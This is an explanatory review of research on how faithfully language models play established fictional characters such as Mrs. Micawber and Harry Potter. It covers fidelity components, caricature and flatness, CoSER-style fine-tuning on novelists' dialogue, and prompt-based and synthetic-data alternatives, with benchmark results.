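# How faithfully language models play established fictional characters, and where they fall into stereotype

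## What it takes for a language model to play an established character

An established character is one who already exists in a published novel, film or game. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now speak as such characters in companion apps, video games and interactive fiction. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 industry report that gave Character.AI over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million chatbot characters. A portrayal of Elizabeth Bennet or Harry Potter can be checked against the books, whereas only the user can say whether a model got the user's own invented character wrong. Fidelity is how closely a portrayal matches its source, and researchers disagree about how well models achieve it and about what makes a portrayal flat.

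### From text prediction to a role

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they have a neural network predict the next word of an enormous body of text, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. After each guess, they adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next guess slightly better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text about people requires modeling those people. Suppose a woman in a story asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict the next sentence well, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. On their account, a pretrained model learns to simulate many real people and fictional characters, somewhat as an author can.

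Novels have been part of that text from the start. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, were trained on a collection of about seven thousand novels, as Roland and So (2026) report in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, and fiction made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA. Companies have not disclosed exactly what they train on today, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cites public statements and lawsuits that make it very likely they still use books. They presumably also use a great deal of writing about books, including plot summaries, reviews, and fan wiki pages that list a character's traits, whereas a novel shows how she talks.

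A pretrained model will continue almost any text in the manner of whoever is speaking. In post-training, developers narrow this range by training the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one more character, which post-training selects and refines, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

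In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant character inside three open models that are now a generation or more old (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They prompted each model to play 275 roles and compared its internal activity across them. The largest difference was between roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and trickster at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end. When they repeated the exercise with traits, calm, methodical and conscientious fell on the Assistant's side, while flippant, mercurial and bitter, the kind of traits many memorable fictional characters have, fell on the opposite side.

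A developer can get a model to play Heathcliff instead of the Assistant by writing instructions or by changing the model. The instructions usually start with a character profile, a written summary of who the character is. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) drew up a profile template after inspecting fifty popular profiles written by users. The template has 28 fields under five headings (personal attributes, personality traits, relationships, motivations, abilities), and a filled-in profile averages around 600 words. Five open models scored about the same whether they received the profile as labelled fields or as continuous prose. Famous characters did not score consistently higher than invented ones. Jun and colleagues caution that both results hold for detailed profiles and may not hold for sparse ones.

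To play a scene, a model needs more than a general profile of its character. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model a description of the scene, the character's motivation in it and the profiles of the other people present. The model's replies can include speech, actions and inner thoughts, but the other characters can't see the thoughts.

How a character should respond also depends on the point in the story. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a former bully who asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry refuses in the early books, hesitates in the middle ones and agrees in the late ones, so a single profile of him for the whole series is bound to get some of these responses wrong. In the paper's tests on five books, all six models came closest to the reference answers when the prompt traced the character's development up to the chapter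 in question. However, a language model had drafted those reference answers, so they are themselves an interpretation of the character.

Developers often add sample lines to the prompt, sometimes retrieving relevant passages from the source as the conversation proceeds. Fine-tuning, unlike these methods, changes the model's parameters. The developer resumes training on examples of the role, typically with the scene and the conversation so far as input and the character's next line as the target. Those lines may be authentic dialogue from the book or synthetic dialogue written by another language model. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that general models can manage basic role-play from a prompt alone, but argues for a dedicated model on largely practical grounds. Such a model should need less prompt adjustment, keep the format and length of its replies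 consistent over a long conversation, store facts about the fictional world in its parameters, and run on a single consumer graphics card.

### The parts of fidelity

Suppose a user asks Mrs. Micawber, the wife of the chronic debtor in Dickens's *David Copperfield*, "Are you going to Plymouth with Mr. Micawber?" and the model replies, "Yes, I am. My family thinks he could find work in the Custom House there, and it's important that we support each other through this change." The reply gets the facts right, but it could have come from a marriage counsellor. When David asks her nearly the same question in the novel, she weeps, vows never to desert her husband, though nobody has suggested that she would, and moves on to the pearl necklace and the coral that went for next to nothing.

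Researchers divide fidelity to a character into different components. *Test-Time-Matching* (2025), a prompting-only method, separates personality, memory and linguistic style. *CharacterBench* (2024), a benchmark, covers memory, knowledge, persona, emotion, morality and believability. A reader would mostly check knowledge, voice, personality, emotion and conduct, and a model can do well on one of these while failing another.

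A model playing a character must also respect the limits of what the character knows. Mrs. Micawber, for example, should know about the Custom House but not how the novel ends. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for role-play across cultures, holds that a character should not give an answer the character wouldn't know, even though the model may know it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested this with scenes in which the model's input contains something the character cannot have taken in, such as a remark in Spanish overheard by someone who doesn't speak it. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

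Eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used the hidden content at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing when the character could not understand the speech, and 72 points above guessing when the character could not hear it. Yet most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely used the hidden content, which shows that current systems can do the task. The success is somewhat brittle, since rearranging the prompt pushed two of the six to 13 and 21 points above guessing.

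Voice is the wording, rhythm, length and manner that mark a line as this character's. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for role-play in literary settings, proposes checking consistency of character by hiding the name and asking whether the output is still recognisable. Its style criteria include catchphrases, sentence patterns and dialect, and penalise a generic "AI assistant" tone. Mrs. Micawber's "I never will desert Mr. Micawber" is a signature line, a phrase readers associate with the character. A model can easily reproduce it word for word while everything around it still sounds like a counsellor.

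A language model can describe a character's personality correctly in an interview and still not act on it when something is at stake. Researchers usually test personality through such interviews, asking the character about its traits and values. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped forty stories partway through and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue them by playing the characters. Another language model graded interviews held along the way, and average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100. Yet a character's trait score did not predict how much the profile changed its decisions. One woman in the stories places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview, with a perfect score, but backed off when the moment came to use force. She also backed off at that point when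 the same model played her with her personality deleted from the prompt.

Emotion is hard to test because a character can feel something without expressing it in speech. *EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark specifically for emotion. A furious character may pass the salt without mentioning her anger. If the model has her announce that she is furious, it has identified the emotion correctly but spoiled the portrayal. Formats that include inner thoughts at least let the model express the feeling outside her dialogue.

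Fidelity is also different from good behaviour, but some tests mix the two. One dimension of *CharacterBench* rewards a model for upholding positive morality even when the character's profile prescribes the opposite, so a model that plays a villain faithfully scores lower on that dimension.

### Caricature and flat characters

The usual complaint about characters played by language models is that they are caricatures. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) adapts a 1975 definition in which a caricature exaggerates certain features of its subject and individuates, meaning that those features set the subject apart from others. A complete distortion is not a caricature, because nobody could tell whom it depicts.

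Cheng and colleagues studied GPT-4's simulations of people from given demographics, such as "a conservative" or "an 80-year-old". They measured individuation by whether a classifier could tell the text for such a person from the text for an unspecified "person". They measured exaggeration by whether the text was closer to words typical of the demographic group or to words typical of the topic being discussed.

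Exaggeration was worst on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and fell as the topic became more specific. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss stereotypes. Texts written as "a woman" scored low for caricature but still contained gender stereotypes, including a post expressing delight at a new vacuum cleaner. The definition of caricature applies more readily to fictional characters than the numerical results do, because demographic groups, unlike characters, have no original text to compare with.

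Applied to Mrs. Micawber, the definition separates two failures that people tend to call "flat". The counsellor's reply lacks individuation because it could belong to anyone. A model that had her swear never to desert Mr. Micawber when the user asked about the weather would make the opposite error. This error is harder to catch because readers of Dickens would still recognise her with the name hidden.

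She is a tricky example, though, because in the book she is not much more than that sentence. The novelist E. M. Forster used her to illustrate flat characters in *People (Continued)*, a chapter of his 1927 book *Aspects of the Novel*. Forster says flat characters are "constructed round a single idea or quality" and can often be summed up in one line. Readers recognise and remember them easily. A round character has more than one side, and Forster's test is whether the character is "capable of surprising in a convincing way". He counts a character who surprises without convincing as flat.

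Forster did not regard flatness as a defect. He considered nearly everyone in Dickens flat, but thought the novels still gave a feeling of human depth. A flat portrayal can therefore be faithful. A model that gave Mrs. Micawber private doubts about her marriage and a measured view of both sides would make her rounder than Dickens did. But even she has more to her than the formula. She likes to review her husband's prospects in corn and coals with the air of a broker, and a portrayal that left this out would be flatter than the original. Because a character can be flat as written, only a comparison with the source can show whether a portrayal is a caricature.

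Round characters are harder for a model to play. Forster remarks that Jane Austen's characters are all "ready for an extended life", though her plots seldom require it of them. A chatbot conversation is that kind of extended life, because the user asks about things that never happen in the novel. Lady Bertram in *Mansfield Park* spends most of the book on a sofa, being kindly and avoiding fatigue, but when her daughters disgrace themselves, she fully grasps how grave it is. A model relying on a summary of her as "indolent and good-natured" would miss the one moment that makes her round.

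### Where the explanations part

Wang and colleagues argue in *CoSER* that models lack authentic material and should be fine-tuned on dialogue written by the character's original author. Others hold that a strong general model already contains many characters, an idea Wang, Chen and Xiao associate with a system called Ditto, and that good profiles, examples or synthetic dialogue will bring them out. A third view is that assistant training is at fault. Jun and colleagues' finding that models play immoral characters worse than moral ones, and that alignment training widens the gap, supports this view.

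These positions lead to different predictions. If models fall short because they lack training on the author's dialogue, a model trained on it should sound like the character even in scenes that aren't in the book, where reciting remembered lines doesn't help. If good material is enough, a current general model with a detailed prompt should do as well as the trained one, including in scenes where the character hides her feelings. If assistant training is the problem, the same profile should produce a flatter character after that training than before it, however good the prompt is.

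## The case for training on the author's own dialogue

Researchers who first tried to train models on authentic dialogue collected much of it by hand. For *Large Language Models Meet Harry Potter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) had four fans extract the conversations from the novels and track 113 characters' attributes and relationships chapter by chapter. This took so much work that the researchers stopped at one series and 1,042 training conversations. For *ChatHaruhi*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) gathered 22,752 dialogues for 32 characters from novels, films, television and other sources. Taking lines from a TV series often meant rewatching it to correct the transcript, so they did this for only two characters.

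Chen and colleagues also showed why a prompt alone might not be enough. They gave the ChatGPT of the time a description of each scene and Harry's current relationships and attributes. In one scene, a friend of his bullying cousin accuses Harry of talking to a snake at the zoo. Harry has good reason to deny it, but ChatGPT had him answer, "Yes, I was." Across the test scenes, human judges preferred the annotators' answers to ChatGPT's about three-quarters of the time.

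Many developers avoided the manual work by having a language model write the training dialogue. Wang and colleagues, who built CoSER, object that synthetic data "compromise authenticity and fidelity to original sources". The objection is serious because a model writing dialogue for Mrs. Micawber can only draw on what it has already learned about her. If it writes her as a marriage counsellor, training on that dialogue will reinforce the mistake, while training on Dickens's lines could correct it.

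Wang and colleagues also complain that earlier datasets consist mainly of exchanges between two speakers, with little information about the situation. A model that sees only Mrs. Micawber's vow can't learn that nobody had asked her to make it. They therefore wanted the author's dialogue together with the circumstances of each line, from far more books than human annotators could cover.

### From novels to training data

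Wang and colleagues obtained the text of 771 books, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Hunger Games*, from the top 1,000 on Goodreads' "Best Books Ever" list. To fit the text into a language model's input, they divided each book into chunks at its chapter headings, merging short chapters and splitting long ones. They asked the model to flag any scene that broke off at the end of a chunk, then carried the unfinished part into the next one.

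They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) to extract plot events and conversations from each chunk. For each event, the model summarized what happened and noted what each character went through. For each conversation, it extracted the dialogue and described the situation and each character's motivation.

Language models often fail to copy long passages word for word, so to recover the full text of a plot event, Wang and colleagues asked only for its first and last sentences and then looked these up in the book. The model also tended not to repeat itself, so a fact already in the plot summary might be missing from the description of the conversation, where an actor would need it. The researchers fixed this with an additional request to fill in the setting without giving away what the characters were about to say.

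Messages can contain actions and thoughts as well as speech, so a silent character can have a message with no speech. The speech always comes from the book's dialogue, but Claude could infer actions and thoughts from the context when the author didn't supply them. In the extracted version of a scene from George R. R. Martin's *A Storm of Swords*, Lysa Arryn accuses her niece Sansa Stark of throwing herself at a man. Sansa thinks, "I'm trembling with fear, but I must defend myself," and says, "That's not true."

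The thought reads more like a caption than like something a frightened girl would think. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that novels often contain few explicit thoughts and that the generated ones "hardly capture characters' sophisticated thinking processes". Only the speech in CoSER is fully "authentic", since it comes from the novelists, while Claude generated some of the thoughts used to train models.

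In the last step, they merged each character's names, so that "Lord Snow" and "Jon Snow" became one person, gathered all the material about that person, and had a language model write a profile from it. The finished dataset covers 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations, averaging about 13 messages each. That is more than twenty times as many conversations as fans produced for Chen and colleagues.

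An automatic pipeline also makes mistakes that fans would probably catch. In *CharacterCraft*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models extracting dialogue from Chinese novels sometimes omit lines or attribute them to the wrong speaker. GPT-4o recovered about 90% of the dialogue, while a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human-corrected examples recovered about 95%. These figures don't apply directly to Claude working on mostly English-language bestsellers, but Wang and colleagues themselves list missing plots, conversations and characters as an unsolved problem.

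### How the training works

Wang and colleagues call their method given-circumstance acting, after Konstantin Stanislavski's practice of having actors perform under specified conditions. They make one training sample for each character in each conversation. Each sample begins with an instruction containing the profiles, the scene and the character's motivation, followed by the conversation. The model predicts only its own character's messages and receives everyone else's as input.

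Wang and colleagues describe this objective in words. In symbols, it amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(M,\,c)} \;\sum_{m_t \in M_c} \log \pi_\theta\left(m_t \mid i_c, m_1, \ldots, m_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $M$ is a conversation, $c$ is one of its characters, $M_c$ is the set of $c$'s messages, and $i_c$ is the instruction for playing $c$. $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a message, given the instruction and the conversation so far. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the character's actual messages. The scene between Sansa and her aunt Lysa yields one sample in which only Sansa's messages count toward the loss and another in which only Lysa's do.

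A single model learns all the characters, so it has to work out from the instruction which one it is playing. These include minor characters with no profile, whose manner the model must infer from the scene. Wang and colleagues varied the wording and format of the instructions. They also left out three elements, each from about half of the samples: the other characters' profiles, the plot summary and the inner thoughts. They did this so that the model would learn to cope with the sparser prompts that real users write.

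They trained two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of role-play. They added the same amount of general instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities, and went through the training set eight times. They used 90% of the books for training and held out the last tenth of every book for testing. They started from the Instruct version of LLaMA, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, so the results show what authentic dialogue adds to an assistant, but not how a model never trained as one would perform.

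### What the training achieved

In CoSER's test, a model plays all the characters in a scene for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original conversation and deducts points for flaws. The 200 test scenes come from the final tenths of books, which Wang and colleagues held out of training. Half the scenes are from books they left out of training entirely. All the comparison models date from 2024 or earlier.

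| Model | Average | Character fidelity | Human-likeness | Storyline quality | Storyline consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER-70B | 59.06 | 48.75 | 53.33 | 75.49 | 58.66 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 55.49 | 43.72 | 45.95 | 74.84 | 57.46 |
| CoSER-8B | 56.45 | 46.90 | 47.23 | 73.04 | 58.61 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 52.99 | 40.22 | 45.36 | 72.29 | 54.10 |
| GPT-4o | 59.95 | 48.95 | 48.93 | 80.33 | 61.59 |
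| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.22 | 45.69 | 48.50 | 77.23 | 57.45 |

Training raised the 70B model's average score by about 3.6 points, leaving it just behind GPT-4o. The two are effectively tied on character fidelity, since the 0.2-point gap is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The small CoSER model also beat the LLaMA model almost nine times its size that had not received this training, which may be the most striking result for anyone with a limited computing budget.

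Most of the 70B model's improvement was in human-likeness (7.4 points) and character fidelity (5.0 points). Storyline quality, which covers how naturally and logically the scene develops, hardly changed. This pattern would fit if novelists' dialogue mainly teaches a model how people in novels talk and helps it less with constructing a scene. Wang and colleagues contrast the gain with the score of 54.74 for Higgs-Llama-3-70B, which was fine-tuned on synthetic dialogue. In their own controlled comparison, however, authentic data led to a score less than a point higher.

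The results on unseen books support the case more than the overall average does. CoSER-70B beat its LLaMA base by 3.3 points on scenes from books used in training and by 3.8 points on scenes from other books, where it also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (60.75 to 60.46). So the benefit can't come only from fine-tuning on earlier chapters of the same novel. These are famous books, however, and many of them were probably in LLaMA's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues say they can't confirm the extent of any model's knowledge of a particular book.

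Authentic dialogue in the prompt also helped more once a model had trained on such dialogue. When Wang and colleagues retrieved one of the character's earlier conversations and added it to the prompt, CoSER-70B's average rose from 59.06 to 62.63 and its fidelity score from 48.75 to 54.86. The same addition barely changed the average of LLaMA 70B without this training, and slightly lowered GPT-4o's. This suggests that the trained model had learned to infer how a character talks from a sample of their speech, though it may also have become more likely to copy the sample.

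Wang and colleagues tested the models' grasp of character with LifeChoice, a set of multiple-choice questions about decisions that characters face in novels. CoSER-70B picked the character's actual decision 93.47% of the time, about 17.5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, which scored 75.96%. The 23% lead that they report is relative. LLaMA 70B had already scored 86.48% before it was trained on dialogue, so the training accounts for only 7 points of the gap. On InCharacter, a personality test, the training raised the 70B model's score from 72.2% to 75.8%, slightly below GPT-4o's 76.5%.

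The human ratings are more clearly in CoSER's favour. Wang and colleagues drew 60 scenes from the test and had seven models perform each one. Three annotators took 20 scenes each and scored every model's version from 1 to 10, using the background and the original conversation for reference. CoSER-70B averaged 6.78, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.20 and GPT-4o 4.97.

Only one person rated each scene, so the ratings don't show how much the annotators would have agreed. A harsh annotator would at least have marked down all seven models. A bigger problem is that the seven didn't include the untrained LLaMA 70B, so the 6.78 doesn't show how much the training contributed. The effect of training is clearer in the smaller pair, where LLaMA 8B scored 3.60 and CoSER-8B scored 4.57. The improvement is substantial, but CoSER-8B still scored below GPT-4o.

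Wang and colleagues support the scores with examples in which CoSER-70B sounds closer to the novel than competing models do. One is a famous line of Lysa Arryn's, and another is a scene in which Cersei Lannister, the disgraced queen of the same series, keeps her anger to herself.

### Short answers and unfamiliar questions

As a side effect of training on dialogue from novels, the CoSER models tended to give brief, conversational answers when Wang and colleagues interviewed them for the personality test, and sometimes declined to answer. Wang and colleagues, who mention this only in an appendix, found that the answers contained too little information to score, so they added a request for "honest and detailed responses" to the prompt. The models were arguably being faithful, since a character like Heathcliff would not answer a questionnaire, but a user who opens an app to talk to Heathcliff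 wants him to respond.

Users also don't talk like the other characters in the book. Yin and colleagues contrast a passage in which Harry tells Hermione Granger that he isn't coming back and has to finish what Dumbledore started with a question a user is more likely to ask, "What's your favorite spell, Hermione?" A model trained only on dialogue from the book gets little practice with questions like that. In a pilot experiment, Yin and colleagues reworded 400 neutral questions in the style of the characters' novels. Six models' scores changed as a result, ranging from a 9% drop to a 4% rise.

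To fix this, they rewrite one side of the conversation. They extract exchanges between two characters from Chinese novels and have GPT-4o explain each line using the surrounding text. They then hide the conversation partner's lines and have the model reconstruct them from the explanations, as an ordinary user might have put them. The character's replies stay as the author wrote them. The resulting dataset has 21,392 dialogues for 369 characters. By a statistical measure of distance, its questions are closer to everyday Chinese conversation than the original lines were. In a manual check of 100 dialogues, annotators judged that 90% of the rewritten questions sounded like a user.

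When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the whole dataset, however, its overall score fell from 6.96 to 6.70. Its average reply shrank from 73 to 27 (presumably Chinese characters), close to the dataset's average of 30. Scores for background knowledge, style and personality fell, while those for emotion and decisions rose slightly. An earlier model that other researchers had fine-tuned on dialogue from novels showed a similar decline. But when Yin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning and retrieved a relevant dialogue from the same dataset as an example for each reply, its score rose to 7.23.

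Yin and colleagues suspect the reason is that dialogue in a novel moves the plot along and can be very short, whereas a chatbot has to keep the user interested and show its personality in each reply. This is plausible, but the experiment leaves room for other explanations. The training set included everyday Chinese chit-chat, which may itself have encouraged short replies. The judge may also have preferred longer replies, in which case part of the lower score is a penalty for matching the length of lines in the novels.

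*EvolvingWorld* edits its sources more heavily. It extracts interactions from 57 well-known books and has a language model refine each one for clarity and readability, moving stray thoughts out of the speech and putting everything into the first person. The model is told to preserve the narrative voice, but a rambling or evasive character is meant to be unclear, and a model asked to improve clarity could easily remove the qualities that made the author's line worth having.

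Li and colleagues had noticed another drawback in 2023, when chatbots they fine-tuned on characters' dialogue in a preliminary experiment made up more facts. They gave no figures, but the risk makes sense because dialogue usually depends on a great deal that the reader already knows. They also noted that many minor characters don't have enough lines to train on. CoSER largely avoids that problem by training one model on all the characters.

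### What work from 2026 adds

Training a small model on a single character now takes very little compute. *TINY_SCHILLER* (2026) fine-tunes a model of half a billion parameters on 7,454 samples of German drama, and then on 127 samples from one character, Moor. The second stage takes three minutes on a consumer graphics card. Plays are convenient training data because they print the speaker's name before each speech. Only three of Moor's samples were held out for evaluation, so the experiment shows that the procedure runs but provides little evidence about whether the result is faithful.

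Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to CoSER in *ACTOR*, where they argue that imitating dialogue isn't enough to learn how a character behaves. They extracted speech and significant actions, including deliberate silences, from 143 literary works and put them in the order they happen in the story. For each behaviour, a language model wrote three alternatives that would fit the situation but not the character. The model being tested must pick the real behaviour out of the four, given the character's profile, history and current scene. The researchers removed names and titles so that a model couldn't answer by recalling the book.

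CoSER-8B chose correctly 57.4% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing but well below the 69.2% of the LLaMA model it was built on. Training on authentic dialogue apparently made it worse at this task. It can't just have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, because the same training raised its LifeChoice score from 61.1% to 69.5%. Perhaps it improved on LifeChoice because it was familiar with the books, but became worse at reasoning from an unfamiliar person's history. The tests' different formats could also be responsible.

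Gao and colleagues' own training uses each real behaviour $y^+$ together with one of the invented alternatives $y^-$. For a context $x$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are weights. The first term falls when the model comes to favour the real behaviour over the alternative more strongly than the reference model does. That can happen even if the real behaviour becomes no more likely, so the second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$, directly rewards a higher probability for it, much as CoSER's loss does. The important addition is the alternative. CoSER shows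 a model what the character did, and this method also shows it what the character would not have done.

The LLaMA 8B model trained this way reached 78.0%. On 28 works that Gao and colleagues kept out of training, it improved from 70.6% to 77.6%. One of their examples is recognisably the end of *A Christmas Carol*, when the reformed Scrooge pretends to be angry with his clerk for arriving late. An untrained Qwen model predicted that Scrooge would punish the clerk, as he would have before his reform, while the trained version chose what he does in the book.

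These gains may overstate how much the trained models learned about character. The same process generated the wrong answers in training and in the test, so the models may have learned to recognise invented behaviour as well as to understand character. Gao and colleagues matched the wrong answers to the real behaviour in length and form, which should reduce the problem. Their models also improved overall on CoSER's open-ended test, where there are no options to choose from, though unevenly across its dimensions.

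Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, use CoSER's training scenes without asking the model to reproduce the author's lines. Qwen3-8B performs a scene, an LLM judge scores the performance, and training makes high-scoring performances more likely. This raised the model's score on CoSER's test from 43.5 to 54.1 out of 100. A variant that also learned from the judge's written criticism reached 51.2. The 10.6-point gain is much larger than the 3.5 points that CoSER-8B gained from imitation, but the starting models differ, and a model trained on a judge's scores may partly be learning what LLM judges score highly.

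In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 65.9 without any of this training. The strength of the underlying model also mattered in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Human annotators ranked the responses by how well they fitted the scene, and they placed a small model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter dialogue first in about 4% of cases, compared with about 36% for ChatGPT with a detailed prompt.

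The older trained model may still be ahead on decisions. CoSER-70B scored 93.47% on LifeChoice, while Sun and colleagues report 87% for GPT-5.4, though the two teams may have set up the test differently. All the models these researchers fine-tuned have 70 billion parameters or fewer, and most are far smaller. The researchers did not test whether the author's dialogue would improve a model as strong as GPT-5.4 or only help weaker ones catch up.

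## The case for prompts, examples and synthetic data

The case against training a large language model on the author's dialogue is that its training data very likely included *David Copperfield* already, so training it on Dickens's lines again would add little. To get the model to play Mrs. Micawber, the developer would need only a good profile, some sample lines or a set of cheaply generated training examples.

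Some evidence supports the premise. In *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing*, Peng and Shang (2025) built a test from famous stories and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 models had memorised scenes from works such as *A Game of Thrones*, so they used a smaller model for the role-play. Gao and colleagues hid titles and names in their multiple-choice test of characters' behaviour, and found that every model scored higher when they put the names back.

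Prompts and synthetic data also have strong practical advantages. A developer can correct a prompt quickly and reuse it with a newer model, whereas CoSER-70B is tied to LLaMA 3.1, which dates from 2024. A generated dataset can include the kinds of questions users ask, which are mostly missing from dialogue in novels.

How much material a model needs is less clear. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive describes giving a model a 300-word description of the main character of a story in progress and telling it to answer as her. The description mentioned that she was half French, and the model started talking about wine and cheese in its first reply. With the full text of the story in the prompt, the model played her well, even on subjects far from the plot. This is one writer's impression of one character, but it suggests that "good material" might mean a full story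 rather than a short description.

guive also suspects that Character.AI's bots get by on short descriptions because the underlying model knows characters like Batman from elsewhere, mainly from fan fiction. If so, the model's prior knowledge is a mixed blessing, since the Batman of fan fiction may differ a good deal from the one in the comics.

### Training data written by a model

*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tried both prompting and generated data. Its prompting method, RoleGPT, starts from a description and a list of catchphrases that GPT-4 wrote for each character. A keyword search finds the five exchanges in the character's script most relevant to the user's question, and the prompt presents them as earlier turns of the same conversation. When GPT-4 compared answers for five Chinese characters, it ranked this version first 63% of the time, compared with 30% for a prompt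 that gave the examples as ordinary text and 9% for a prompt without examples.

The researchers then used the prompted model to write training data. GPT-4 answered nearly 3,000 everyday instructions in the voices of 100 characters. When told to count a list of three fruits, Hannibal Lecter replies "Three, my dear" and compliments the selection. GPT-3.5 wrote further questions and answers about each character's life, with confidence ratings that the researchers used to discard bad ones. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on the English part of this data, and human raters preferred it to RoleGPT 52% of the time.

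Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on raw dialogue from the scripts. This model scored 8.1 for word overlap with the reference answers, lower than both LLaMA without fine-tuning (16.9) and the model fine-tuned on synthetic data (36.2). They attribute the low score to noise in the scripts. However, GPT models wrote all the in-character reference answers, which favours a model trained on GPT's writing, and film scripts contain few examples of tasks such as counting fruit.

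A more informative test used ten characters left out of training. The model trained on synthetic data imitated their style much better than Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained on general instructions (41.3 to 23.2), but scored about the same on knowledge of them (25.7 to 25.9). It had learned to imitate a manner of speaking from a description and a few catchphrases, but it needed another source for facts about the character.

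Ditto, a 2024 system from Keming Lu and three co-authors, takes the idea further. Their paper's title, *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, means that a single model holds many characters at once and a prompt can select any of them. If that is right, a model can write its own training data without a stronger model to imitate. According to *OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Ditto's developers collected about 4,000 characters from Wikipedia and generated the role-play data by self-simulation.

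*OpenCharacter* uses no established characters. It starts with Persona Hub, a public collection of one-sentence descriptions of invented people, and uses GPT-4o to expand about 20,000 of them into profiles. For example, the description of a writer who documents a pioneer's influence became a profile of Eleanor Whitfield, a 42-year-old from Portland, Oregon, who wears rectangular glasses and has travelled for two decades.

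The researchers compared two ways of writing answers for these characters. In response rewriting, a language model restates an existing answer in the character's manner. In response generation, the model sees only the question and the character's profile and writes a new answer. One question was whether brain cells can travel long distances. Eleanor's rewritten answer keeps the details and citations of the original. In the generated answer, she mentions her dusty tomes and explains that the cells stay put while their extensions grow. Both answers begin by calling the question fascinating, which sounds more like a chatbot than a historian.

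Generating new answers worked better than rewriting existing ones in every comparison. When the researchers trained LLaMA 3 8B Instruct on generated answers to general questions, it scored 4.60 to 4.66 out of 5, compared with 4.35 to 4.37 after training on rewritten answers. They suspect the original answers were poor. They still recommend rewriting for characters from novels and games, because a generated answer may include facts that don't belong in the fictional world.

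The final model scored 4.52 on PersonaGym, a test with 200 personas and GPT-4o as the judge. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 4.48 and 4.53, so "comparable to GPT-4o" is a fair description. But LLaMA 3 8B Instruct had scored 4.45 before this training. The improvement came from two of the five measures, linguistic habits (4.05 to 4.27) and toxicity control (4.58 to 4.78), while two others fell slightly. Toxicity control has little to do with portraying a character, so nearly half of the small gain doesn't reflect better role-play. The final model also scored below the larger LLaMA model that generated its training data (4.58). And the 200 personas don't come from books, so the test can't show how synthetic data affects fidelity to an author.

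Language models can also generate harder scenes to practise on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents*, train one model, the Actor, on scenes from CoSER, while a second model, the Rewriter, edits the profiles and scenes to expose the Actor's weaknesses. For an original scene $c$ and its rewritten version $\hat{c}$, the Rewriter's reward is

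$$R(\hat{c}) = \bar{s}(c) - \bar{s}(\hat{c})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is an LLM judge's average score for three of the Actor's responses. The Rewriter therefore earns more when the Actor does worse on the new scene than on the old one. The rewritten scenes join the training pool, and the cycle repeats.

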